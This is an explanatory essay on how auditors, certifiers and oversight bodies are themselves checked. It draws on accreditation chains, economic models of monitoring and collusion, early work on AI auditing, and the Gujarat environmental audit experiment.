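# How auditors and oversight bodies are checked, and when their approval should be withdrawn

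## What does it mean to check an auditor?

An auditor is a person or organisation that examines a company, product or system (the auditee) for the benefit of other people and reports a conclusion. Financial auditors, test laboratories, factory certifiers, safety inspectors and outside evaluators of AI systems are all auditors. Most people who rely on an auditor's work cannot repeat it, so they trust the auditor instead. Checking an auditor means finding out whether the auditor has earned that trust.

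ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards organisations maintain together, defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. Somebody has to set those requirements before the audit starts, so an auditor can do everything right and still miss a danger they don't cover.

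### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose a British factory makes door hinges and advertises a certificate to ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. The factory's managers hired a certification firm, whose staff visited, read the records and issued the certificate. The firm is vouching for the factory's management system, meaning that the factory has procedures for controlling quality and follows them. ISO 9001 applies to any organisation, whatever it makes (UKAS, *Accreditation vs Certification*, 2020), so the certificate does not guarantee that the hinges work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does not endorse the certificate either. It writes standards but issues no certificates, and it lets nobody use its logo in connection with one.

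One link up, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses certification firms and laboratories and vouches that they are competent for a stated kind of work, the scope of their accreditation. It does not vouch for each certificate they issue, so the firm can hold a sound accreditation and still have misjudged this factory.

The British government and foreign peers check UKAS. The Department for Business and Trade's *Accreditation* sets out the rules, under which UKAS is the country's only national accreditation body, the government must monitor it at regular intervals, and it must undergo regular peer evaluation. According to the IAF (2026), an international association of accreditation bodies, confidence in the worldwide system rests on peer evaluation. These reviewers vouch for the way UKAS works, without having seen a hinge themselves.

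Assurance higher up the chain is less about any one product but affects more of them. A careless accreditation body weakens the certificates of every certifier it has approved, not just those of one certifier. Payments also go up the chain, from the factory to the certifier and from the certifier to UKAS, which gets most of its income from customer fees.

### Certified, accredited, designated, registered

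ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is the formal recognition that a certification body operates according to international standards. For example, a factory may hold a certificate from a certifier that holds an accreditation. Laboratories and inspection bodies can also be accredited. Designation means that a state names an organisation to carry out legally required checks, often before a product goes on sale. The EU calls such organisations notified bodies. Registration puts a firm on an official list, which in many trades is a condition of doing the work. "Approval" is the general word for an auditor's accreditation, designation, registration or licence.

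A certifier does not always need accreditation, and ISO says that one without it may still be reputable. The Department for Business and Trade reports that British certification bodies are worried about the growing number of firms that certify without UKAS accreditation. It also warns that a firm that falsely suggests it is accredited may be committing an offence.

Registration is the weakest of these signals. Every firm that audits US public companies or securities dealers must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee public company auditors. Other firms can register too, and the PCAOB (2024) estimated that roughly 40 to 50 per cent of registered firms do no audit work that requires registration. Its inspectors have nothing to inspect at those firms, because it can inspect only audits of public companies and dealers. Some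 firms nevertheless advertised their registration as a "seal of approval", and in February 2024 the board proposed a rule against such misleading claims.

Similarly, registering a medical device factory with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not "in any way denote approval" of the factory or its products, according to *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number* (2025, FindLaw copy). A maker who suggests otherwise has misbranded the device.

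### Method, organisation, overseer

When a check goes wrong, the fault may lie in the method, in the organisation that applied it, or in the body that approved the organisation. Consider a laboratory test for lead in toys. If the test cannot detect one common lead compound, even careful laboratories that use it will pass bad toys, and replacing a laboratory will not fix the problem. If the test works but one laboratory invents its readings, only that laboratory's reports are in doubt. If the accreditation body approved laboratories without looking at their work, none of its approvals is evidence that a laboratory is competent, though many of the laboratories may be excellent.

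A single scandal can raise doubts about the auditor, the auditing method and the overseer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys audit schemes in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields for lessons about AI. One of its cases is the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while paying Arthur Andersen both to audit its accounts and to advise it. The scandal called Andersen's work into question. According to Raji and colleagues, it also prompted a reassessment of American auditing standards and the creation of an overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

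### Six ways a checker fails

1. The auditor lacks skill. Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, in a study that Raji and colleagues cite.
2. The auditor depends on the auditee. Andersen was afraid of losing Enron, a very lucrative client.
3. The auditor is dishonest. Staff at the American audit firm BF Borgers copied old working papers, changed the dates and passed them off as new work, as the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), found.
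4. The scope is too narrow. Until 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran regular tests of face recognition software without measuring demographic differences. It thus overlooked that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, Raji and colleagues note.
5. The auditor has too little access. The consultancy that audited HireVue, a seller of automated job interviews, reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and made no independent evaluation of the company's data or models.
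6. Change has overtaken the method. Faced with medical devices that contain AI, the FDA largely deferred to the makers' own benchmarks, which rested on limited, retrospective data.

Each of these problems needs its own remedy. Training and peer review made food inspectors more accurate and more consistent in a randomised trial. Training would not have stopped the forgeries at BF Borgers, and the SEC permanently barred the firm and its owner from practising before it. Reducing an auditor's dependence means changing who chooses and pays it. A narrow scope is often the fault of whoever wrote the requirements, and in that case a new auditor would have the same gap. An auditor with too little access needs a contract or a law that opens the records. An outdated method needs replacing, and somebody has to recheck the results it produced.

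A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. Making a company change auditors periodically reduces the familiarity that biases judgement, but the new auditor knows less about the company, and Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence on such rotation. The evidence on stricter standards is also mixed. A Belgian move towards more rule-based procedures reduced errors in financial audits and made auditors more independent, but other research that Raji and colleagues cite links overly detailed standards to a box-ticking mindset, which leaves auditors worse at handling unusual cases.

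### Why a clean record proves little

After most audits, nobody ever independently checks whether the auditor was right. The report that the accounts are fair or the boiler is safe stands unless a failure exposes a mistake. Many faults never cause a failure, or cause one only years later.

Sham audits can pass as real ones for years. Between January 2021 and June 2023, BF Borgers's audits and reviews for 369 clients went into more than 1,500 SEC filings. At least 75 per cent of those filings drew on work that broke PCAOB standards. Yet the firm stated in its audit reports in more than 500 filings that it had met the standards, so an investor who read only the report could not tell whether the audit was a sham.

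The same difficulty returns one level up, among the people who inspect auditors. Suppose that a share *p* of audits is truly deficient and that inspectors miss a share *m* of the deficient ones. Leaving false alarms aside, the deficiency rate they report is

*p* × (1 − *m*)

A low published rate can come from a small *p*, which means good auditors, or from a large *m*, which means lax inspectors, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

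Inspectors from America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they examined at the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) in both 2022 and 2023. The rate fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer at the board for 12 years, puts the odds that chance alone produced the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved that much. But the rate would also have fallen to 8 per cent if their audits were no better than in 2024 and inspectors had let three in five deficient audits pass. It could also have fallen that far if inspectors had picked easier audits.

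Kramer suspects that the board's inspections were lax. The SEC, which supervises the board, had replaced all but one of its members and cut its budget. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. The board had published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but offered no explanation for this much larger one. This evidence is circumstantial, and Kramer concedes that any answer is speculative, since the law keeps draft findings and the firms' objections to them confidential. The clients' own audit committees could ask the firms which findings were dropped between the draft and final reports, and Congress could probably demand the same information. It would be better still to have an independent team redo a sample of the inspections and compare the results.

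### Early warnings about AI auditors

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) raised the problem for AI when AI auditing was barely a profession. The researchers listed 438 people and 189 organisations in or near the field, surveyed 152 people and interviewed industry leaders. Only 56 of those surveyed had taken part in an audit of an AI system, and most respondents were American, so the percentages are rough. Still, the results suggest that most auditors improvised. Just 7 per cent used a standardised framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results; several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. "There are literally no standards", an internal audit lead at a social media company told them. Anyone who wanted to check such an auditor had no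 agreed standard to apply and very little documentation to examine.

The auditors also had little power to make auditees act on their findings. About 65 per cent had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 80 per cent had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

Of 13 policy options, 75 respondents ranked the formal accreditation of AI auditors last. Auditors protecting their own trade cannot fully explain this, because 96 of the 152 respondents had never audited an AI system. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommended a formal system for evaluating auditors, possibly including accreditation. They warned that it could become a rubber stamp, or exclude the journalists and community groups with the strongest motives to expose harmful systems.

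Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in other industries and found that whenever the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor, the auditor needed accreditation. They proposed an oversight board for AI audits, citing the PCAOB as a precedent. The board would monitor auditors, set rules on independence and discipline offenders. It might also vet auditors for access to AI systems. They considered lack of access the field's most significant weakness. They preferred accreditation by a professional organisation to state licensing, partly because licensing restricts supply and partly because studies of accountants and dentists had found that stricter licensing did little to improve quality. Their case for accreditation is weaker than their wording suggests, because the studies they cite measure the effects of training, standards and inspection, and their evidence on accreditation itself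 shows mainly that it is common.

The two papers define a "third-party" audit differently. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call a consultancy hired by an AI company a second party, and reserve "third party" for auditors who have no contract with the company. Raji and colleagues count a hired but ostensibly independent firm as a third party, and the ISO/IEC definition also depends on independence from the provider, regardless of who pays. A company that advertises a third-party audit may be using either definition.

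Two years later, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) pointed out in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that there was still no agreement on whether an AI auditor should examine the data, the model or the company's management, or on what score counted as a pass. Qualified auditors were scarce, and rival organisations had begun to offer credentials. Faveri and colleagues feared that competition would make these credentials cheaper and quicker to earn but lower their quality, and they wanted policymakers to set a minimum standard of training. The first US state law on who may audit AI came in 2026, in California. Six large companies agreed to hire outside auditors the same year.

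## If every checker needs a checker, where does the chain end?

UKAS answers to the British government and to foreign peers, but those peers need checking too. In a satire about husbands who set guards over their wives, the Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. Plato had dismissed the problem some five centuries earlier. In his *Republic*, Socrates says that a city's guardians must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) observes that public attitudes to officials are now often closer to Juvenal's view than to Plato's. Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, gives modern cases, such as a fishery monitor who takes bribes to ignore overfishing.

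### The regress, step by step

Suppose that three things are true:

1. Every guard cheats whenever cheating pays.
2. Cheating pays unless an honest guard is watching.
3. The guards stand in a line, and each watches the one before.

The last guard in the line cheats because nobody watches them. The guard before them then has no honest watcher and cheats too, and so on back to the first. Adding another guard doesn't solve this, because the new last guard is also unwatched. An endless line would have no last guard, but as Hurwicz notes, "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Having one guard watch several others doesn't help much either, because the guards have limited capacity.

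Anyone who thinks honest checking is possible must therefore reject one of the three assumptions. Some economists called a rule self-enforcing if following it was a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Hurwicz replies that this definition counts only the strategies the rules allow, while the "true game" also includes the illegal ones people consider. For example, a rule may look stable because an inspector does better with a strict report than a lenient one, but it stops being stable once the inspector thinks of writing the report at home without a visit. Enforcement succeeds only if the real consequences make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones.

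Hurwicz's solutions reject each of the three assumptions at some point. Some people will not cheat even when they would gain from it. He calls them "intervenors" if they also have the power or standing to restrain the guards below them, and gives certain judges as an example. He says that intervenors exist, though they may be rare.

Cheating can also be deterred without an honest watcher. Spikes in a car park slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, and nobody has to guard the spikes. Officials can also act against cheating out of ambition. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials, none of them elected, then set up a sting and had the culprits prosecuted. The sting advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame.

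Finally, the chain can form a loop. Voters can remove an elected supervisor who tolerates corrupt police, even though the same police keep order among the voters. Similarly, guard 1 can watch the treasure while guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3.

The circle is the weakest of these proposals. Hurwicz says that it works if being watched makes people truthful, but that is in doubt, since three guards can also agree to split the treasure. The sting is a single anecdote without names or dates. It shows that self-interested officials can police one another, but it gives no reason to expect that they usually will. Hurwicz accepts this and cites Prohibition as a law that nobody ever enforced effectively.

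### Paying a monitor to look

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives a self-interested monitor a reason both to look and to tell the truth. Rahman's 2010 working paper illustrates the problem with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can collect it without counting. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

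Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

The general version has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson, and runs as follows:

1. The owner privately tells Friday to work or, once in a while, to shirk. Robinson does not hear the instruction.
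2. Robinson looks at what Friday is doing, which costs him effort, or he rests.
3. Robinson reports that Friday worked or that Friday shirked.
4. The owner compares the report with the instruction and pays Robinson if they match. Friday earns a bonus for work that Robinson confirms.

Suppose that looking costs Robinson 1 and that 5 per cent of cases are secret tests, in which Friday shirks on instruction. The owner pays a bonus *B* for reporting a test correctly and charges a penalty *F* for accusing Friday in an ordinary case. A report of "worked" earns nothing beyond the basic wage. Robinson has three strategies worth considering:

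| What Robinson does | Average gain per case |
|---|---|
| Looks and reports truthfully | 0.05*B* − 1 |
| Rests and always reports "worked" | 0 |
| Rests and always reports "shirked" | 0.05*B* − 0.95*F* |

The monitor does at least as well by looking as by always reporting "worked" if *B* is 20 or more, and at least as well as by always accusing Friday if *F* is at least 1/0.95, or about 1.053, so a penalty of 1.06 is enough. With a bonus of 20 and no penalty, a monitor who accuses everybody without looking gains 1 per case, while an honest one breaks even.

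Rahman's own payments look different but give the same incentives. If *μ* is the probability that Friday is told to work, Robinson receives 1/*μ* for a correct "worked", 1/(1 − *μ*) for a correct "shirked" and nothing for an error. At *μ* = 0.95 these payments are about 1.05 and 20. The only difference from the example is that Robinson gets an extra 1.05 in every ordinary case whatever he reports, which doesn't affect which report is best. In Rahman's version, Robinson earns 2 on average if he looks. If he rests and always gives the same report, he earns 1 on average whichever report he chooses and saves effort worth 1, so he does equally well. A slightly larger bonus and penalty would make looking strictly better.

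Rarer tests need larger bonuses. The bonus must be 100 if one case in 100 is a test, and 1,000 if one in 1,000 is. The owner still pays an average of 1 per case, because she pays the larger bonus less often. With fewer tests, she loses less of Friday's work. Rahman suggests that she could avoid even this loss by giving Friday a harmless secret instruction, such as to change the colour of his socks.

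### Virtual enforcement

Ideally, the owner would like Friday to always work and Robinson never to spend effort checking him. No contract achieves exactly that. If Robinson never checks, Friday's pay cannot depend on his effort, so he shirks. The owner also cannot have Friday always work and Robinson check him, because Robinson would already know what to report and wouldn't bother checking.

The owner can still get as close to the ideal as she likes by asking Robinson to look in a small share of cases and Friday to shirk in a small share. Rahman calls an outcome "virtually enforceable" when workable contracts can get arbitrarily close to it. But the payments grow without limit as she gets closer. If Robinson looks in one case out of ten, Friday's bonus for confirmed work has to be ten times the cost of the work. Real budgets therefore limit how small the share of tests can be. If the largest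 bonus the owner can credibly promise is 20, at least 5 per cent of cases must be tests.

The contract has no second monitor, and Rahman proves a general result that explains why it doesn't need one. Suppose Robinson finds a shortcut. If it would change his reports in some situation, the owner can create that situation from time to time and make the shortcut costly. If it would never change his reports, whatever Friday does, the shortcut detects shirking as well as looking does, and nobody needs to stop it. Robinson might then find a shortcut within that shortcut, but this must eventually end if he has only finitely many options.

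### Where the contract breaks

Friday, the worker, can reveal his instructions to Robinson, the monitor. Both can then idle all day while Robinson still gives the right answer every time, so his record looks perfect to the owner. Rahman concedes that the contract does not prevent this collusion. He can adjust the payments so that Friday has no reason to tell Robinson the truth for free, but he cannot stop Robinson from paying for it. He says a collusion-proof contract becomes possible with a second worker.

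The contract also fails if the monitor can recognise every test at a glance, because he will pass the tests and ignore everything else. If Robinson recognises half the tests without effort, only about 2.6 per cent of the remaining cases are tests, and the bonus needed to make him look at those cases rises from 20 to 39. If he recognises nine in ten, it rises to 191. An oversight body that plants seeded faults, known defects that an auditor ought to find, therefore has to make them resemble real ones.

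The scheme can also penalize an auditor for honestly reporting a genuine offence. If Friday shirks against orders and Robinson reports it, the report does not match the instruction and Robinson loses money. This never happens in the model, because Friday obeys, but it would happen often with real auditees. An oversight body would therefore have to recheck an auditor's accusation before treating it as false.

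Above all, the owner must want the truth. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz raised the question of the monitor's incentives in 1972 and proposed making the monitor the owner, who keeps whatever profit is left. Rahman objects that Robinson, the monitor, would then have to pay Friday, the worker, from his own profit, and so would never confirm that Friday had worked. Friday cannot be the owner either, because he would be setting the trick questions about himself. A company that hires its own auditor is in much the same position as Friday would be. It has little reason to plant faults in its own records and pay the auditor for finding them, which is why a field experiment in Gujarat, India, removed the auditee's control over the auditor's pay.

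### When the guard makes a deal

Rahman's contract addresses laziness, while a separate line of theory concerns monitors who know the truth and sell their silence. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, and a supervisor who inspects a sample. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. If the supervisor and the worker cannot trade favours, the owner's problem is easy, because a fixed salary leaves the supervisor with no reason to lie and the owner can base the worker's pay on the supervisor's report.

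If the worker and supervisor can trade favours in secret, the worker can share the gain from a clean report with the supervisor. The supervisor then under-reports faults, and the owner learns nothing however much she pays, so she would do better not to hire a supervisor. Tirole presents this as an extreme case, because the owner has no other evidence of quality.

The favour is usually something harder to prove than cash. A foreman who covers for his workers avoids trouble in the workshop. Defence contractors give jobs to civil servants who have dealt with them, and can always say that they hired for talent. Tirole's evidence comes mostly from such observations and from a sociologist's studies of a French accounting office and the French tobacco monopoly, so it shows that these deals occur but not how common they are. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical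 Agency*, add that the auditee may pay the supervisor not to investigate, which leaves no finding to suppress.

Long relationships make such deals easier to keep, since each side can repay the other later. Tirole uses this to explain why organisations hire consultants and move supervisors between posts. It is harder to strike a deal with an outsider who will soon leave. He does not consider this a complete answer, noting that a special police corps that checks the police also needs a checker.

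### What a second auditor adds

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, with external auditors, who are expensive but do not collude. The best contract may send in the external auditor at random. Harsher penalties for the manager have a drawback, because a manager with more to lose will offer a larger bribe. These results assume that the external auditor is honest, so they place the end of the chain there without explaining why that auditor needs no checker.

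In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée dropped that assumption. Two corruptible supervisors, Ada and Ben, inspect the same company and report separately. Suppose the company would gain 100 from a false report. It has to bribe both supervisors, so it can offer them at most 50 each. If Ben lies and Ada tells the truth, only Ada has evidence for her report. The owner then punishes Ben, which costs him 60, and pays Ada a reward of 70.

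| | Ben tells the truth | Ben lies |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's payoff if she tells the truth | 0 | 70 |
| Ada's payoff if she lies | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 |

Ada and Ben each do better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. The punishment and the reward must each exceed the bribe. The reward also can't exceed the 100 at stake, or a supervisor and the company could profit by staging an exposure.

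Two inspections cost twice as much as one, which is why, according to Kofman and Lawarrée, such an effective scheme is not more common. Ada and Ben must also be unable to talk to each other, and collusion becomes more likely if they meet repeatedly. The scheme therefore suits a large pool of auditors better than a trade with only a few firms.

Sending Ben only some of the time would save money. But under reasonable limits on rewards and punishments, this fails if the supervisors always know, or never know, who went first. The owner can solve this by sometimes telling Ben that Ada has already been there, and hiding from the company whether he knows. The owner sends Ben only after Ada gives a clean report. So if Ben knows she has been there and the company has something to hide, he can be sure that she took a bribe and that exposing her will earn him the reward. He will then ask for a bigger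 bribe than the company can afford after paying Ada.

Keeping a monitor's pay secret can also help prevent bribery. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows that an owner can gain by randomising a monitor's incentives and letting only the monitor know the result, because a company that does not know how much the monitor earns for honesty does not know how large a bribe to offer. Whether the owner gains depends on what private information the parties already have.

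Stopping all collusion may cost more than it is worth. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) points out that an owner who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes. Tolerating some corruption saves that money but weakens deterrence. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that auditing is not worthwhile, even with very stiff sanctions for fraud, if the owner cannot commit to it in advance and the auditor is easy to compromise. They conclude that this creates a demand for independent external auditors.

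### Auditees learn who is weak

Managers who cheat without being caught become less confident that their auditor is competent, and so see less risk in cheating again. Suppose they begin 80 per cent sure that the auditor is competent, and that a competent auditor has a 30 per cent chance of catching them in any year they cheat, while an incompetent one has none. They then put their risk of being caught in the first year at 24 per cent. If they cheat for five years without being caught, their confidence in the auditor falls to 40 per cent by Bayes' rule, and they put their risk in the sixth year at 12 per cent, half the first-year figure.

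*Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) models this kind of learning. Neither the monitor nor the auditee knows for certain whether the monitor is skilled, the skill decays without effort, and the monitor is rewarded only for catching violations. While the monitor's reputation is high, the auditee complies. With nothing to catch, the monitor lets the skill decay, and the reputation falls until the auditee has reason to cheat. The monitor then makes an effort again, but as time passes without a detection, both sides lose faith in the monitor, who eventually gives up.

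Term limits for monitors reduce cheating in this model because a replacement arrives before the auditee can profit from having worn down the old monitor. Marinovic and Szydlowski also find that long-serving monitors begin to accept bribes that newer ones refuse. These are theoretical results, and the decay at high reputation depends on paying monitors only for detections. Secret tests would help by giving a good auditor something to find in quiet years. Long quiet spells are normal, since monitors missed about 70 per cent of corporate manipulation in research that Marinovic and Szydlowski cite.

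### Six places to stop

| Where the chain ends | Why the last checker is honest | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Secret tests | Any case might be a test | Somebody who wants the truth sets the tests, keeps them secret and pays as promised |
| Mutual checking | Each checker profits by exposing the other | The checkers cannot coordinate, and evidence shows who lied |
| Observable outcomes | Pay depends on a result that everybody can see | The result arrives soon and reflects the checker's work |
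| Publicity | Outsiders can compare the report with the evidence | The evidence is open, and outsiders can understand it and act on it |
| Liability | A checker who approves a fault pays for the harm | The harm surfaces, a court traces it to the checker, and the checker can pay |
| People who care about the result | They would not cheat even if it paid | Such people exist, others can identify them, and they have power |

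Where the owner can observe outcomes, the simplest solution is to judge the supervisor by them. Tirole notes that if she can see a result that depends on quality, she can tie the supervisor's pay to it, and the supervisor will then put pressure on the worker. This suits a sales team better than a boiler inspector, whose mistakes may take years to cause an explosion.

Liability has the same weakness. Suppose that 5 per cent of boilers are faulty, that one missed fault in fifty ever causes visible harm, and that a proper inspection costs the inspector 1. Damages then have to reach 1,000 before inspecting is worthwhile, and a small firm might go bankrupt before paying that much. If an owner instead plants faults at the same rate and pays a bonus for each one found, a bonus of 20 is enough, because she already knows where she planted them. Inspectors who are liable only for missed faults also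 have an incentive to reject sound boilers.

Publicity works only if someone brings the facts to people who can punish a bad checker, such as Hurwicz's voters. An insider who does so risks retaliation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an authority that reacts too predictably to complaints reveals who complained, which lets the offender frighten people into silence. They recommend first getting people to complain, then increasing enforcement without letting the response reveal any more about who complained.

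*Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) asks whether a society can learn facts through investigators with no ethical motive when information is easy to manipulate. The answer depends on whether people can keep gathering new evidence. Anybody who doubts a laboratory's measurement of lead in a toy can buy the same toy and measure it again, so the last checker can be whoever still has doubts. But nobody can repeat an inspection of a factory as it was on one afternoon in March, so people who rely on the inspector's account need the inspector to have been honest.

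## Why do auditors approve what they should reject?

In most audit markets, the auditee chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues find this arrangement in audits of company accounts, food safety, timber and carbon offsets, among others. An auditor may lose a client by failing it, but usually loses nothing by wrongly passing it, because nobody finds out.

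The auditee can also shop around for a lenient auditor. Suppose nine auditors in ten would reject a factory. If its managers pick one auditor at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of approval. If they can sound out ten auditors before signing a contract, the chance that at least one will approve is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Strict auditors then lose business to lenient ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want standard contract terms that would stop AI companies from shopping for auditors like this.

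An auditor who also sells the client advice or training is under more pressure to approve, because they may lose that income too if the audit goes badly. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites research that found auditors were more lenient when they had lucrative chances to sell other services, and also when they faced more competition. Competition can encourage leniency because the client buying the audit often wants to pass.

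Auditors can approve what they should reject without taking a bribe or even consciously lying. Duflo and colleagues cite researchers who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

### What an auditor has to lose

Defenders of the arrangement reply that an auditor's signature is worth paying for only if others trust it. Suppose an audit firm earns a profit of 10 a year from each client and keeps each client for five years. Refusing to pass one bad client costs the firm 50. Passing it risks a scandal that drives every client away, which would cost a firm with 100 clients 5,000. That firm should therefore refuse if the chance of a scandal is more than 1 per cent. A firm with only five clients would lose 250, so its threshold is 20 per cent. Lawsuits add to the loss in both cases.

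This argument assumes that somebody discovers the mistake and that clients leave an auditor with a bad reputation. A company that needs investors' money might leave, because investors would distrust its accounts. But a factory that needs a certificate only to satisfy the law benefits from an auditor known to be lenient. And the person who signs the report may care less about the audit firm's 100 clients than about the one client their own income depends on.

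Credit rating agencies have well-known names to protect, which may have limited the bias in their ratings but did not remove it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the colleagues who dealt with the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

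### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, which has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hires an audit firm, whose staff are supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution and send the results to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports and void that auditor's reports on other plants.

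Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

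Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something different. Their sample was all 473 plants eligible for this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules were:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
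2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

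Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare an auditor's reading of a chimney or drain with one taken by someone who had no reason to please the plant.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found 59 per cent over it. Some 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. The back-checks would have shown the same cluster if plants had really been aiming to stay just under the limit, so the auditors were inventing numbers. They even made some very clean plants look worse than they were, probably because making up a passing reading cost less than taking a real one.

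The pattern was similar across all pollutants:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Miss rate: share of excessive readings that auditors failed to report | 65% | 14% |

The miss rates follow from the other figures if auditors never reported a clean reading as excessive. The new rules cut false reports by about four-fifths.

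In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. Removing the worst firms but keeping the old rules would have left the other firms with the same reasons to lie.

### What happened to the pollution

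Plants facing honest audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average difference shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1 per cent of readings, because part of it comes from a few extremely high readings at plants under the old rules.

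The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or power of about one plant in ten. Without such penalties, honest audits might not have reduced pollution.

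### Which change mattered?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher flat fee and back-checks, because the researchers introduced them together. With only 473 plants, they could not test each change separately. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor work if plants chose their auditors.

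Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old rules, but the researchers estimate that taking the measurements cost them 26,000 rupees more than inventing them. An auditor who wanted only the extra money could have accepted it and kept inventing measurements.

The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Accuracy pay probably helped, but the researchers did not randomise it, so another change that year could have caused the rise. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised they could be back-checked there too.

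Duflo and colleagues note that back-checks work much like the secret tests in Rahman's contract. Pollution varies from day to day, so an auditor has to measure it to know what a back-check will find, and nobody needs to plant a fault to test the auditor.

The results come from one state, and the auditors knew that the new rules would last only two years. A permanent scheme might work better, because auditors would have more future income to lose, or worse, because plants would have more time to find ways to bribe them.

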